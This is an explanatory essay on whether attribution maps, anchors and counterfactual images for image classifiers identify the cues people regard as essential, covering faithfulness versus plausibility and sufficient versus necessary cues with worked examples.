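# Do explanations of image classifiers find the cues that people regard as essential?

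## What it means for an explanation to find the essential cues

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and outputs a label. Suppose it labels a picture of a duck on a pond "duck". A person asked what makes this a picture of a duck would point to the bird, or if pressed, perhaps to its bill or the curve of its head. The classifier outputs only the label, which it computes from the numbers that make up the picture, and some pixels affect that calculation more than others. Those pixels may belong to the bird, but they may also belong to the water, since photographs of ducks often include water.

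To find out which cues a classifier uses, researchers run an explanation method, a program that probes the classifier and produces something a person can look at. The most common output is an attribution map, often called a saliency map, which scores each pixel or region by its contribution to the label. An anchor is a set of regions that keeps the label the same when the rest of the picture changes, and a counterfactual image is an altered picture that the classifier labels differently. Whether any of these shows the parts that people regard as essential depends on three things that are easy to confuse: what the classifier uses, what the explanation shows, and what people think the label requires.

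### Classifiers and ImageNet

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A common size for classifiers is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. The classifier uses them to compute a score for each of its categories, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. An explanation of the label "duck" describes where in the picture the "duck" score came from.

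The categories come from the training data, which in much of this research is ImageNet, a collection of web photographs organized by the nouns in a lexical database called WordNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that ImageNet had 14,197,122 images as of August 2014. The yearly competition it describes used a subset with 1,000 categories, and an "ImageNet classifier" is usually a network trained on those 1,000. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) gives the standard split as 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Some of the categories are narrow, such as the red-breasted merganser, a diving duck that is among the examples in *Salient ImageNet* (2021).

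Each photograph has a single label, and in the classification task a program has to name the object but not locate it. A classifier that recognises a merganser by the water is therefore not penalised, as long as it gives the right label. In 2011 the organisers added a second task, in which a program also had to draw a box around the object, to test whether programs had learned what the object itself looks like or only its surroundings.

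Most image classifiers are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network passes small filters over the picture, each responding to a pattern among neighbouring pixels, and stacks many layers of these filters. Early layers respond to colours and textures, and later ones to shapes and objects (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023, *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*). A vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds a code for its position, and then updates each list using those of all the other patches, however far apart they are. It has to learn from examples nearly all of the neighbourhood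 structure that a convolutional network has built into each layer. The two kinds of network are now close in accuracy. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.2 percent correct on ImageNet for a mid-sized transformer and 83.8 percent for a convolutional network of about the same size.

Neither kind of network processes a picture the way a person does. People see sharply only in a small central area and move their eyes from place to place, whereas a standard convolutional network, as Müller and colleagues stress, processes the whole image. A blank region on a map of human gaze is one that nobody looked at, while a blank region on an attribution map, if the map is right, is one that the network processed like any other but that contributed little to the label. Some authors call both kinds of map "attention maps", which hides this difference.

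### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier uses, and plausible to the extent that it agrees with human judgement of what matters. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) stressed this distinction for language-processing programs in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they defined plausibility as how convincing people find an explanation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the same two terms for image classifiers in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*. Researchers typically test faithfulness by deleting or inserting the highlighted pixels and measuring how the classifier's performance changes. They test plausibility by asking people for ratings or, more recently, by computing how closely the highlighting resembles a map of human attention.

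*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful map as one that marks every region that substantially influences the output and no other region. If the "duck" score depends on the bird and the water together, a map that marks only the bird is unfaithful because it omits the water, though it will look right to anyone who sees it.

An explanation can mark the cues people regard as essential without being faithful to the classifier, and it can be faithful without marking those cues. A program that had learned from thousands of human drawings to outline whatever people would outline would mark the duck every time without using the classifier at all. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by looking that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They would also keep correct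 labels out of the test, because wrong answers need explaining too. If the classifier calls the duck a teapot, knowing where the duck is does not help explain why.

Not everyone accepts this order of priorities. *There is More to Attention* (2025) takes maps of human gaze as the ground truth for explanations and argues that plausibility should come before other criteria, since the maps are for people to read. This is partly right, because a map that no one can understand explains nothing. But the paper also claims that agreement with human gaze gives insight into the model's decision, which follows only if the model relies on what people look at, and that is in doubt. If the model relies on something else, a plausible explanation can do more harm than an odd-looking one. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing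 explanation that has little to do with how the program arrived at it.

### When the explanation and people disagree

Suppose the attribution map for the duck photograph highlights the pond, while people mark the bird. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, list three possible reasons for such a mismatch. The classifier may depend on the pond. It may instead depend on the bird, in which case the explanation method is wrong. Or people may be mistaken about which parts they need to recognize the duck.

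Finally, the cues people mark as essential may not be the ones they use to recognise an object. Someone who points to the bill when asked may recognise a duck at a hundred metres from a brown shape floating on a pond, without seeing the bill. Müller and colleagues note that people asked to select the relevant segments of a scene begin with all the segments of the object, which may not be the areas they use to classify it. People also use context to recognise objects. Human markings are therefore evidence of what people regard as essential, but only indirect evidence of how they see.

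Measuring the similarity between the two maps cannot distinguish these readings, because all of them predict the same low number. Distinguishing them requires more than one kind of intervention. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of breast X-rays, tests the map and the classifier separately, and both tests suit the pond example. To check the map, it replaces the most highly scored pixels in one run and the least highly scored in another. If the map is faithful, the classifier's score should fall further in the first run. To check the classifier, it fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, measures the fall in score, and subtracts the average fall from doing the same to regions of identical shape elsewhere. For the duck, this would mean painting the bird out with water and comparing the fall in score with that from painting over duck-shaped pieces of pond. Neither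 test shows whether people are right about which parts they need to recognize the object. Testing that requires showing people the parts and seeing whether they can still name the object.

Some mismatches are smaller than they seem, because the person's explanation and the method's answer different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?". Similarly, the whole bird may be a good answer to why this is a duck, while the bill alone may better answer why it is a duck and not a goose.

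A match settles less than one might hope. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, cross two distinctions, whether the model relies on what people would rely on and whether the explanation is faithful, and ask how a measure of plausibility would score each combination. Put in terms of the duck, their answers are these:

| The classifier relies on | The explanation is | Agreement with people |
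|---|---|---|
| the duck | faithful | high |
| the duck | unfaithful | low |
| the water | faithful | low |
| the water | unfaithful | uncertain |

The "uncertain" case is the problem. If a classifier depends on the water but the map wrongly marks the bird, the result looks like success. Wang and Wang's example of how this could happen is an edge detector, a simple routine that traces outlines, which would follow the duck whatever the classifier was doing. It would also do well when the classifier does rely on the duck, so "low" is too definite a rating for an unfaithful explanation in that case. Wang and Wang also argue that when an explanation departs from human expectation, the fault should be attributed to the model, since explanations are meant to expose such departures. That is right only once other evidence has shown the explanation to be faithful.

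Even a faithful map on the right object shows only where the classifier's evidence lies, not what the evidence is. A network that responds to the texture of feathers and one that responds to the outline of a bird may produce much the same map. Agreement between the person and the network on the label doesn't show that they use the same cues either. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, make the general point that a network can predict human judgements well without using the information that people use.

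### Sufficient and necessary cues

"Essential" has two meanings that ordinary speech seldom separates. A part of an image may be sufficient for the label, meaning that it is enough for the label to apply, or necessary, meaning that the label is lost without it. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) describes sufficiency and necessity as the building blocks of all successful explanations. An essential cue is a part of the image that people judge sufficient or necessary for the label.

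Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give both notions an exact sense for classifiers by masking, which means covering pixels with some filler. Take a set of pixels *S* in an image *x*:

- *S* is sufficient if the classifier gives its original label when only *S* is visible and everything else is masked.
- *S* is necessary if the classifier gives a different label when only *S* is masked and everything else is visible.

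In both cases *S* must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the same condition. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses a graded version, in which a set is sufficient if the output stays within a small margin of the original, and necessary if removing it brings the output close to the model's average output when it has no information about the picture. This definition of necessity is stricter. If covering the bill turns "duck" into "goose", the bill is necessary under Kelly and Chockler's definition, but it may not be under the graded one, because the "duck" score may still be far above that average.

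A sufficient set of cues can differ from a necessary one because pictures are redundant. Suppose the classifier can recognise a duck from either the head or the body alone. The head is then sufficient but not necessary, because the classifier can still recognise the duck from its body when the head is covered. The classifier fails only when both the head and the body are disrupted, for instance by covering the bill and the wing. The bill and wing together are therefore necessary, but the classifier may not recognise a duck from those two parts alone on a blank background.

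The same split appears in tests of faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a test of sufficiency and a test of removal can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In a hypothetical example, the full photograph has a "duck" score of 0.90, one map marks the head, and another marks the bill and wing.

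| Marked region | Score with only this region visible | Score with this region removed |
|---|---|---|
| head | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| bill and wing | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Keeping only the marked region lowers the classifier's score by 0.05 when the region is the head and by 0.50 when it is the bill and wing, so the head is the better explanation on this test. Removing the marked region lowers the score by 0.10 for the head and 0.60 for the bill and wing. A larger drop is better here, so the bill and wing are the better explanation. Shanklin and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that the general idea of faithfulness leaves choices open, and that these have to be made according to the purpose of the explanation.

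A set of pixels that is enough for an image classifier to produce a label can stop being enough when more of the image is added. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a classifier labels a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug "ladybug". When a few more pixels from the photograph are added, it changes the label to a kind of newt, but it labels the whole photograph "ladybug" again. Whether a cue counts as necessary can also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Filling in a duck with black leaves a duck-shaped hole, while filling it in with water leaves an empty pond, and a cue may be necessary with one filler but not the other.

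People, including experimenters, can confuse necessary cues with sufficient ones without noticing. Schuessler and Weiß (2019), in *Minimalistic Explanations*, asked volunteers to mark the regions most relevant to a label and told them, if in doubt, to think of regions whose removal would make the object much harder to identify. They were asking for necessary cues, but they then tested whether the cues were sufficient by having other people name the object from cut-outs of the marked regions alone. A volunteer could follow the instruction perfectly and still produce a cut-out that no one recognises.

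Researchers have tested whether explanations find essential cues in several ways. Some have compared attribution maps with maps of what people marked or looked at, asked people to name objects from the parts an explanation selected, or compared counterfactual images with people's own edits. Others have planted a cue in the training data so that they would know in advance what the classifier relies on, or have compared explanations with medical experts' markings.

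## What attribution, anchor and counterfactual methods compute

Attribution maps, anchors and counterfactual images all try to find out what a classifier uses by examining how its output would differ if the picture were different. The methods differ in what they change and what they replace it with, and those choices determine whether a method can find a sufficient cue, a necessary cue or neither. In the formulas below, $x$ is the photograph, $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for "duck", and $c(x)$ is the label it outputs.

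### Maps computed inside the network

The simplest attribution map is the input gradient. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the weights would show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but for pictures very close to a given photograph $x_0$ it behaves almost like one:

$$f(x) \approx w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

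Each number in $w$ is a slope, the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value changes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. Each pixel has three slopes, one per colour value, and their map shows the largest in absolute size.

The slope at a pixel does not measure how much that pixel contributes to the score. If the classifier has so much evidence for the duck that its score has levelled off, nudging any one pixel hardly changes the score, and the slopes are close to zero even on the beak. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, count this saturation among the weaknesses of gradient maps.

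Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, takes slopes at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. The filters there respond to things like object parts, yet the layer still keeps track of where in the picture each response came from. Filter $k$ produces a small grid of responses $A^k$, which has 14 × 14 cells in VGG, a widely used network. Grad-CAM averages the slopes over the $Z$ cells of each grid, uses the averages as weights to add the grids together, and sets negative totals to zero:

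$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because these probably belong to other objects. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the label "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", whereas a refined version of the pixel gradient gives nearly the same map for both. Grad-CAM's map is coarse, however. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a duck's whole beak may fall into one cell.

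Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score itself and divides it up. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, pass the score backwards from layer to layer until every pixel holds a share $R_d$, and they require the total to stay the same at each step, so that $f(x) = \sum_d R_d$. In the basic rule, a unit $k$ hands its relevance $R_k$ to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one fed in, which is its activation $a_i$ times the connection weight $w_{ik}$:

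$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

If a unit with relevance 2 receives +3 from one input and −1 from another, the two inputs get 3 and −1, and the map can show evidence against the duck as well as for it. But if the unit receives +3 and −2.9, the same rule gives 60 and −58. These shares still add up to 2, but they are much larger. Bach and colleagues point out that the rule needs adapting where the denominator is zero. They also show that many rules make the pixel values add up to the score, including one under which every pixel counts in favour of whatever the classifier decided. Meeting this requirement therefore doesn't prove that a map is faithful.

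Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a photograph of a chihuahua. The maps for "chihuahua", "French bulldog" and "tennis ball" were hard to tell apart. All three highlighted the same parts of the dog, which is plausible for "chihuahua" but strange for "tennis ball".

### Maps computed from altered pictures

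Other methods treat the classifier as a sealed box and feed it altered pictures. The most direct is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of the picture and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The value of a region $r$ is the fall in the score when only that region is covered:

$$\Delta_r = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r)$$

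Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many places at once and at random. A pixel's importance is the average score over all the masked pictures in which that pixel stayed visible. With $N$ random masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, which are near 1 where the picture shows and near 0 where it is dark, the estimate for pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\,N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda)$$

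where $\odot$ multiplies picture and mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility of a pixel. Masking each pixel independently would sprinkle the picture with noise that can itself upset the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw a small grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it with soft edges and shift it by a random amount. In one of their examples a classifier finds a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" falls on the one black sheep.

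LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cuts the photograph into superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. It greys out random selections of them, runs the classifier on each result $z$, and fits a weighted sum $g$ to the scores. With $z'_i = 1$ if superpixel $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey, LIME chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$$

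The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from the original, so lightly altered pictures count most. To keep the explanation readable, LIME gives nonzero weights to at most a fixed number of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no such map can explain a classifier that labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. The tone covers the whole picture, so no region's presence or absence accounts for the label.

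Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of an input as the players. Imagine the regions of the duck photograph appearing one by one in random order. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment it appears. If $F$ is the set of all regions and $v(S)$ is the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, the value of region $i$ is

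$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of giving each region a single number has all three of these properties: the numbers add up to the score, an absent region gets zero, and if revealing a region raises a second classifier's score by at least as much as the first's, whatever else is visible, the region's number is at least as high for the second. LIME's usual settings do not yield these values, but the same fitting procedure does with the particular form of $\pi_x$ that Lundberg and Lee derive.

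Vermeire and Martens divided an image of a chihuahua into 37 segments, which gives $2^{37}$, or about 137 billion, possible selections. That is too many to test, so the software tries a small random sample, and the result varies with the sample. Vermeire and Martens explained each of 100 cat photographs ten times. Of the segments that LIME ranked among the most important in at least one run, an average of only 68 percent ranked that high in every run. For Shapley values the figure was 60 percent. A difference between a single map and a person's judgment may therefore be partly due to chance.

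### Anchors

An anchor consists of regions without scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, keep a chosen set $A$ of superpixels as they are and superimpose another picture over the rest. Repeating this with different pictures gives a supply of collages $z$, and the precision of $A$ is the share of collages that keep the original label. For $A$ to be an anchor, its precision must reach a threshold $\tau$, which they set at 0.95:

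$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}[c(z) = c(x)]\big] \ge \tau$$

Here $D(z \mid A)$ is the distribution of collages in which $A$ is intact. The algorithm can't try every collage, so it estimates precision from samples and accepts $A$ only if $P(\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge \tau) \ge 1 - \delta$, with $\delta = 0.05$.

The whole photograph always passes this test but explains nothing, so the algorithm selects, among the sets of regions that pass, the one with the highest coverage, $\mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[A(z)]$. Coverage is the share of altered pictures, made without protecting any region, that leave every region of $A$ intact. Each region added to $A$ lowers its coverage, so anchors with high coverage are small.

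The search for an anchor starts with the empty set and tries adding each superpixel in turn. It estimates the precision of each candidate, using most of its samples on candidates that are hard to tell apart. It keeps the ten best, extends each by one more superpixel, and repeats. Of all the sets that pass the threshold, it returns the one with the highest coverage. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of anchors for text, the default software takes a shortcut and looks for the shortest anchor instead.

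Coverage means less for images than for tables. An anchor for a table of loan applications is a rule that a reader can apply to the next applicant, but an anchor for a photograph consists of particular superpixels, which no other photograph contains. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that their image alterations do not allow comparisons across images. Their user study, with 26 students, used tables and questions about pictures, but not image classification.

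In the paper's image example, the anchor for a photograph labelled "beagle" consisted of various parts of the dog. Ribeiro and colleagues show collages, which they call bizarre, that the network still labels "beagle" with more than 90 percent confidence. They conclude that things people would consider essential, such as having legs, not being underwater and not having a human body, are "not quite as essential to the neural network". In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used an earlier version of the method and found an anchor for "zebra" that included neither four legs nor a head. They called this very different from the patterns people use.

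Neither example supports so strong a contrast. An anchor shows that some regions are enough for the classifier, but it doesn't show that people would need more. Nobody showed the collages to people. A person who had to pick one of a thousand labels for a beagle's face on a human body might well pick "beagle", and most people can name a zebra from a patch of stripes. Legs are an essential part of a beagle's body, but people don't need to see them to recognise the dog.

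Anchors also include more regions when the classifier's confidence is low. If a photograph lies close to the boundary between two labels, almost any alteration changes its label, so the anchor must include many regions to keep the label the same.

### Removing regions until the label changes

Instead of regions that keep the label, one can look for regions whose removal changes it. Vermeire and Martens search for a set $E$ of segments that satisfies two conditions:

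$$c(x \setminus E) \ne c(x), \qquad c(x \setminus E') = c(x) \ \text{ for every smaller } E' \subset E$$

This is Kelly and Chockler's definition of a necessary set, applied to segments instead of pixels. The procedure first removes each segment alone. If no single removal changes the label, it takes the segment whose removal lowered the score most and tries removing each of the others along with it. It keeps extending whichever set has lowered the score most so far, until the label changes. The set it returns can contain a smaller set that would also change the label. Vermeire and Martens checked 100 cat photographs and found such a smaller set in two and none in 96. They could not finish checking the other two because there were too many subsets to try.

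When two segments near the chihuahua's nose were removed, the classifier labelled the image a French bulldog. The two breeds have similar eyes but different noses, though Vermeire and Martens thought a person would probably have named the eyes first. The explanation still included the nose when they divided the image differently or removed segments in other ways.

High attribution scores are a poor guide to which sets of segments will change the label when removed. For the cat photographs, Vermeire and Martens removed the segments ranked highest by LIME or by Shapley values, taking as many as their own method had needed to change the label. The label changed in 49 percent of cases with LIME and 62 percent with Shapley values.

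A variant of the procedure removes segments until the classifier outputs a chosen label, which helps to explain mistakes. In 27 of 65 photographs of a computer mouse that the classifier had labelled "desktop computer", the variant failed to reach "mouse" within 15 seconds. In one picture, the classifier did not output "mouse" even when only the mouse was left, so a cue that any person would call sufficient was not sufficient for this classifier.

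### Beak, water and body

A small example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose we divide the duck photograph into three regions, the beak, the water and the rest of the bird, and set the score to 1 when a classifier outputs "duck" and 0 when it doesn't. One classifier outputs "duck" when the beak or the water is visible, and another does so only when both are. Neither uses the rest of the bird.

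With three regions, the Shapley formula weights a region's effect on the score by 1/3 when the region appears first, 1/6 when it appears after one particular other region, and 1/3 when it appears last. Under the "or" rule, the beak changes the score if it appears first (1/3) or after the body alone (1/6), for a total of 1/2. Under the "and" rule, it changes the score if it appears after the water alone (1/6) or after both other regions (1/3), which is also 1/2. Under both rules, the water gets 1/2 as well and the body gets 0. The two classifiers therefore have the same Shapley map, even though one needs only the beak or the water and the other needs both.

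| | Duck if beak OR water | Duck if beak AND water |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (beak, water, body) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Occlusion, one region at a time | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| RISE, each region visible half the time | 1, 1, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 |
| Smallest sufficient sets | {beak}, {water} | {beak, water} |
| Smallest label-changing removals | {beak, water} | {beak}, {water} |

The bottom two rows are mirror images: the sets that suffice under one rule are the removals that change the label under the other.

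Occlusion distinguishes the two classifiers, but it returns an empty map for the first, the "or" rule, because when either cue is covered, the other is still enough to produce the label. The input gradient fails in the same way on a smooth version of this rule, because slightly weakening one cue changes nothing when both are fully visible. RISE gives different numbers for the two rules, but the gap between the used regions and the unused body is 1/4 in both, so a heat map coloured from its lowest value to its highest looks the same. LIME gives one half, one half and zero for both classifiers if every altered picture counts equally. Its usual weighting, which favours lightly altered pictures, makes the two results differ and moves them towards those of occlusion.

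Suppose a person marks only the beak. Any measure of overlap between this marking and the Shapley map gives the same result under both rules. Yet the beak is enough for the classifier, as it is for the person, only under "or". Shapley values and LIME divide the credit for a score among regions, but they cannot distinguish a region that is sufficient alone from one that is only part of a necessary combination.

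An anchor shows that a set is enough, but not that it is the only one. Under the "or" rule, {beak} and {water} have equal coverage, and the algorithm returns whichever it finds first. If that is the beak, the explanation matches what a person would say and does not reveal that the classifier would also label a picture of an empty pond "duck". A removal search on the same photograph returns {beak, water}, which reveals the role of the water but not whether the beak alone would be enough. Comparing a classifier with people's essential cues requires both searches, and each must list every smallest set instead of stopping at one.

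### What fills the gap

In practice, a method can only replace a region's pixels with other pixels, whereas the example relied on the region being absent. Each kind of replacement distorts the result differently.

The simplest way to hide a region is to fill it with a plain colour. Vermeire and Martens note that black has little effect on a region that was already dark, and any other fixed colour has the same problem with regions close to it in colour. A plain fill can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues describe an oval patch of picture on an even background, which a classifier may confidently label "balloon". Blurring removes fine detail but keeps large shapes, so it works better for hiding a cue like plumage than one like an outline. Petsiuk and colleagues found it unhelpful for small regions, because a good classifier can guess the missing detail from what surrounds it.

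The anchors algorithm keeps one region of the image and covers the rest with a random photograph, which avoids flat patches. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this makes explanations more robust than covering the rest with grey, since the label then has to hold when other real objects are in view. But a region may fail as an anchor only because a striking object in the second photograph happened to lie next to it.

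Chang and colleagues let a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, fill the hole from what surrounds it. The score without region $r$ becomes an average over plausible fillings:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\big]$$

They then search for one of two regions. The smallest deletion region minimises the infilled picture's score plus a penalty on the region's size. To find the smallest supporting region, the search keeps the region, infills everything else, and looks for the highest score from the least area. These are graded versions of a necessary and a sufficient set, respectively. Chang and colleagues preferred the second for their experiments because deletion produced more stray specks. ImageNet has 999 labels other than "drake", and a meaningless speckle can push a picture of a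 drake into one of them, but it is much harder to produce the one right label by accident.

In a comparison of six kinds of filling on 1,971 ImageNet photographs, the strongest generative model left the smallest share of the highlighted area outside the box around the object. Treating everything outside the box as an artefact is reasonable as a rough check for specks, but it would also penalise a map that correctly showed a classifier relying on something outside the box, such as a pond.

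Realistic filling has a drawback, which the three-region example shows. Suppose the generative model always paints a beak when given a duck's body without one. Under the "or" rule, the body alone now yields "duck" because the infilled picture has a beak. Any one of the three regions is then enough, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and changing the label requires removing all three. The classifier hasn't changed and still doesn't use the body. A Shapley value computed with a plain fill measures the effect of a region's pixels, but a realistic fill makes it measure the information the region carries about the cues the classifier uses.

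Lundberg and Lee build this second meaning into their definition, where the score for a set of visible regions is the expected score given those regions. To make this practical, they assume that regions vary independently or that the network is linear, and each assumption amounts to using a cruder fill. Because no fill is neutral, there is much stronger evidence that a region is a cue when it is necessary under grey, blur and a generated background than when it is necessary under only one fill.

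### Swapped regions and edited images

Removing parts of an image shows which parts support the classifier's label, but not what would support a different one. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) instead replaces parts of the image with patches from a second photograph that the classifier gives the other label. To explain why the classifier labels a bird a crested auklet rather than a red-faced cormorant, the method looks for the fewest patches from the cormorant photograph that change the label to "cormorant" when put into the auklet photograph. In the paper's leading example, the patch it finds shows the beak.

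The exchange happens inside the network. If $h(x)$ is the grid of features that the convolutional layers compute from picture $x$, the grid for the hybrid is

$$h(x^*) = (1 - a) \circ h(x) + a \circ P\,h(x')$$

where $x'$ is the second photograph, $P$ rearranges its cells so that any cell can go anywhere, and $a$ has a 1 for each cell to be replaced and a 0 for the others. The aim is to change the label with as few ones as possible. Goyal and colleagues add one swap at a time, always the one that most raises the new label's score. On a grid of 16 by 16 cells, that means 65,536 candidate swaps at each step.

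People learning to tell bird species apart did better with these explanations than with example pictures alone. But the network never processes an actual picture with the swapped beak. Each cell also draws on pixels around its own patch, so a "beak" cell may also reflect some of the cormorant's surroundings.

A more general approach allows any change at all and penalises its size. Wachter and colleagues proposed this form of search for decisions such as loan applications. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, write the quantity to minimise as

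$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \lambda\,\ell\big(f(x'), y'\big) + d(x', x)$$

Here $x'$ is the edited picture, $y'$ is the desired label, $\ell$ measures how far the classifier is from giving that label, and $d$ measures how far the edit strays from the original. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on changing the label relative to staying close to the original.

This works well enough for a loan application with ten entries, but it usually fails for a photograph, because the smallest edit that changes the label is one that nobody can see. A standard picture has 150,528 values, typically on a scale of 256 levels. Suppose that moving one value by one level changes the "goose" score by only 0.0001 on average. Moving every value by one level in whichever direction raises the goose score then adds about 15 to it, which can easily lift it above the duck score. In symbols, the edit is $x' = x + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x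 f_{\text{goose}}(x))$ with a tiny $\eta$. The edited picture, called an adversarial example, still looks like the same duck to a person. It satisfies both conditions in the formula, a new label and a short distance, but a person learns nothing about ducks or geese from it.

The usual remedy is to accept only edits that yield a believable photograph. Most recent methods do this with a diffusion model, a generative network that has learned to remove noise from pictures. They first blend the photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

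$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The smaller $\bar\alpha_t$ is, the more noise there is and the more detail it buries. The model then removes the noise step by step, rebuilding the picture from what it has learned about photographs in general. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture is not something photographs contain, so it tends not to survive, whereas a longer neck or a different beak can. To steer the result towards the new label, each step adds the classifier's gradient to the model's estimate of the noise:

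$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y' \mid x_t)$$

Ordinary classifiers are not trained on partly noisy images, so their gradients on them are unreliable. DiME therefore generates a clean image at every step and computes the gradient on that image, which takes about 1,800 steps per explanation. DVCE can use a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, to help guide image generation. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) object in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* that the result may then depend more on the second classifier than on the one being explained.

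Luu and colleagues avoid the helper by deciding in advance where changes may happen. They use a Grad-CAM-type attribution map to select the region, and the diffusion model repaints only that region, so the rest of the picture stays close to the original. In their example, an Egyptian cat becomes a Persian cat by growing longer, fluffier fur. Errors in the map carry over to the counterfactuals, so if the map misses the pond, the counterfactuals will not change it.

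A counterfactual image can look realistic and still be adversarial. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out that classifiers have local quirks even among realistic images, and that a search for the smallest change will find them. They train a smoother copy of the classifier and follow its gradient, stopping only when the original classifier's score has crossed the threshold. To find several counterfactuals, they prevent each new search from repeating the changes of the last. This can show, for example, that a hair-colour classifier switches from "blond" to "not blond" when the hair is darkened and also, separately, when a beard is added. The beard is the more valuable finding for a comparison with the cues people regard as essential, and a method that returns only the nearest edit may never show it.

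Oueslati and colleagues build the classifier into the diffusion model itself. The classifier works through a layer of named concepts, which a user can switch on or off to edit the image. This makes the changes easy to name, but the method explains the built-in classifier, not one that somebody has already trained and deployed.

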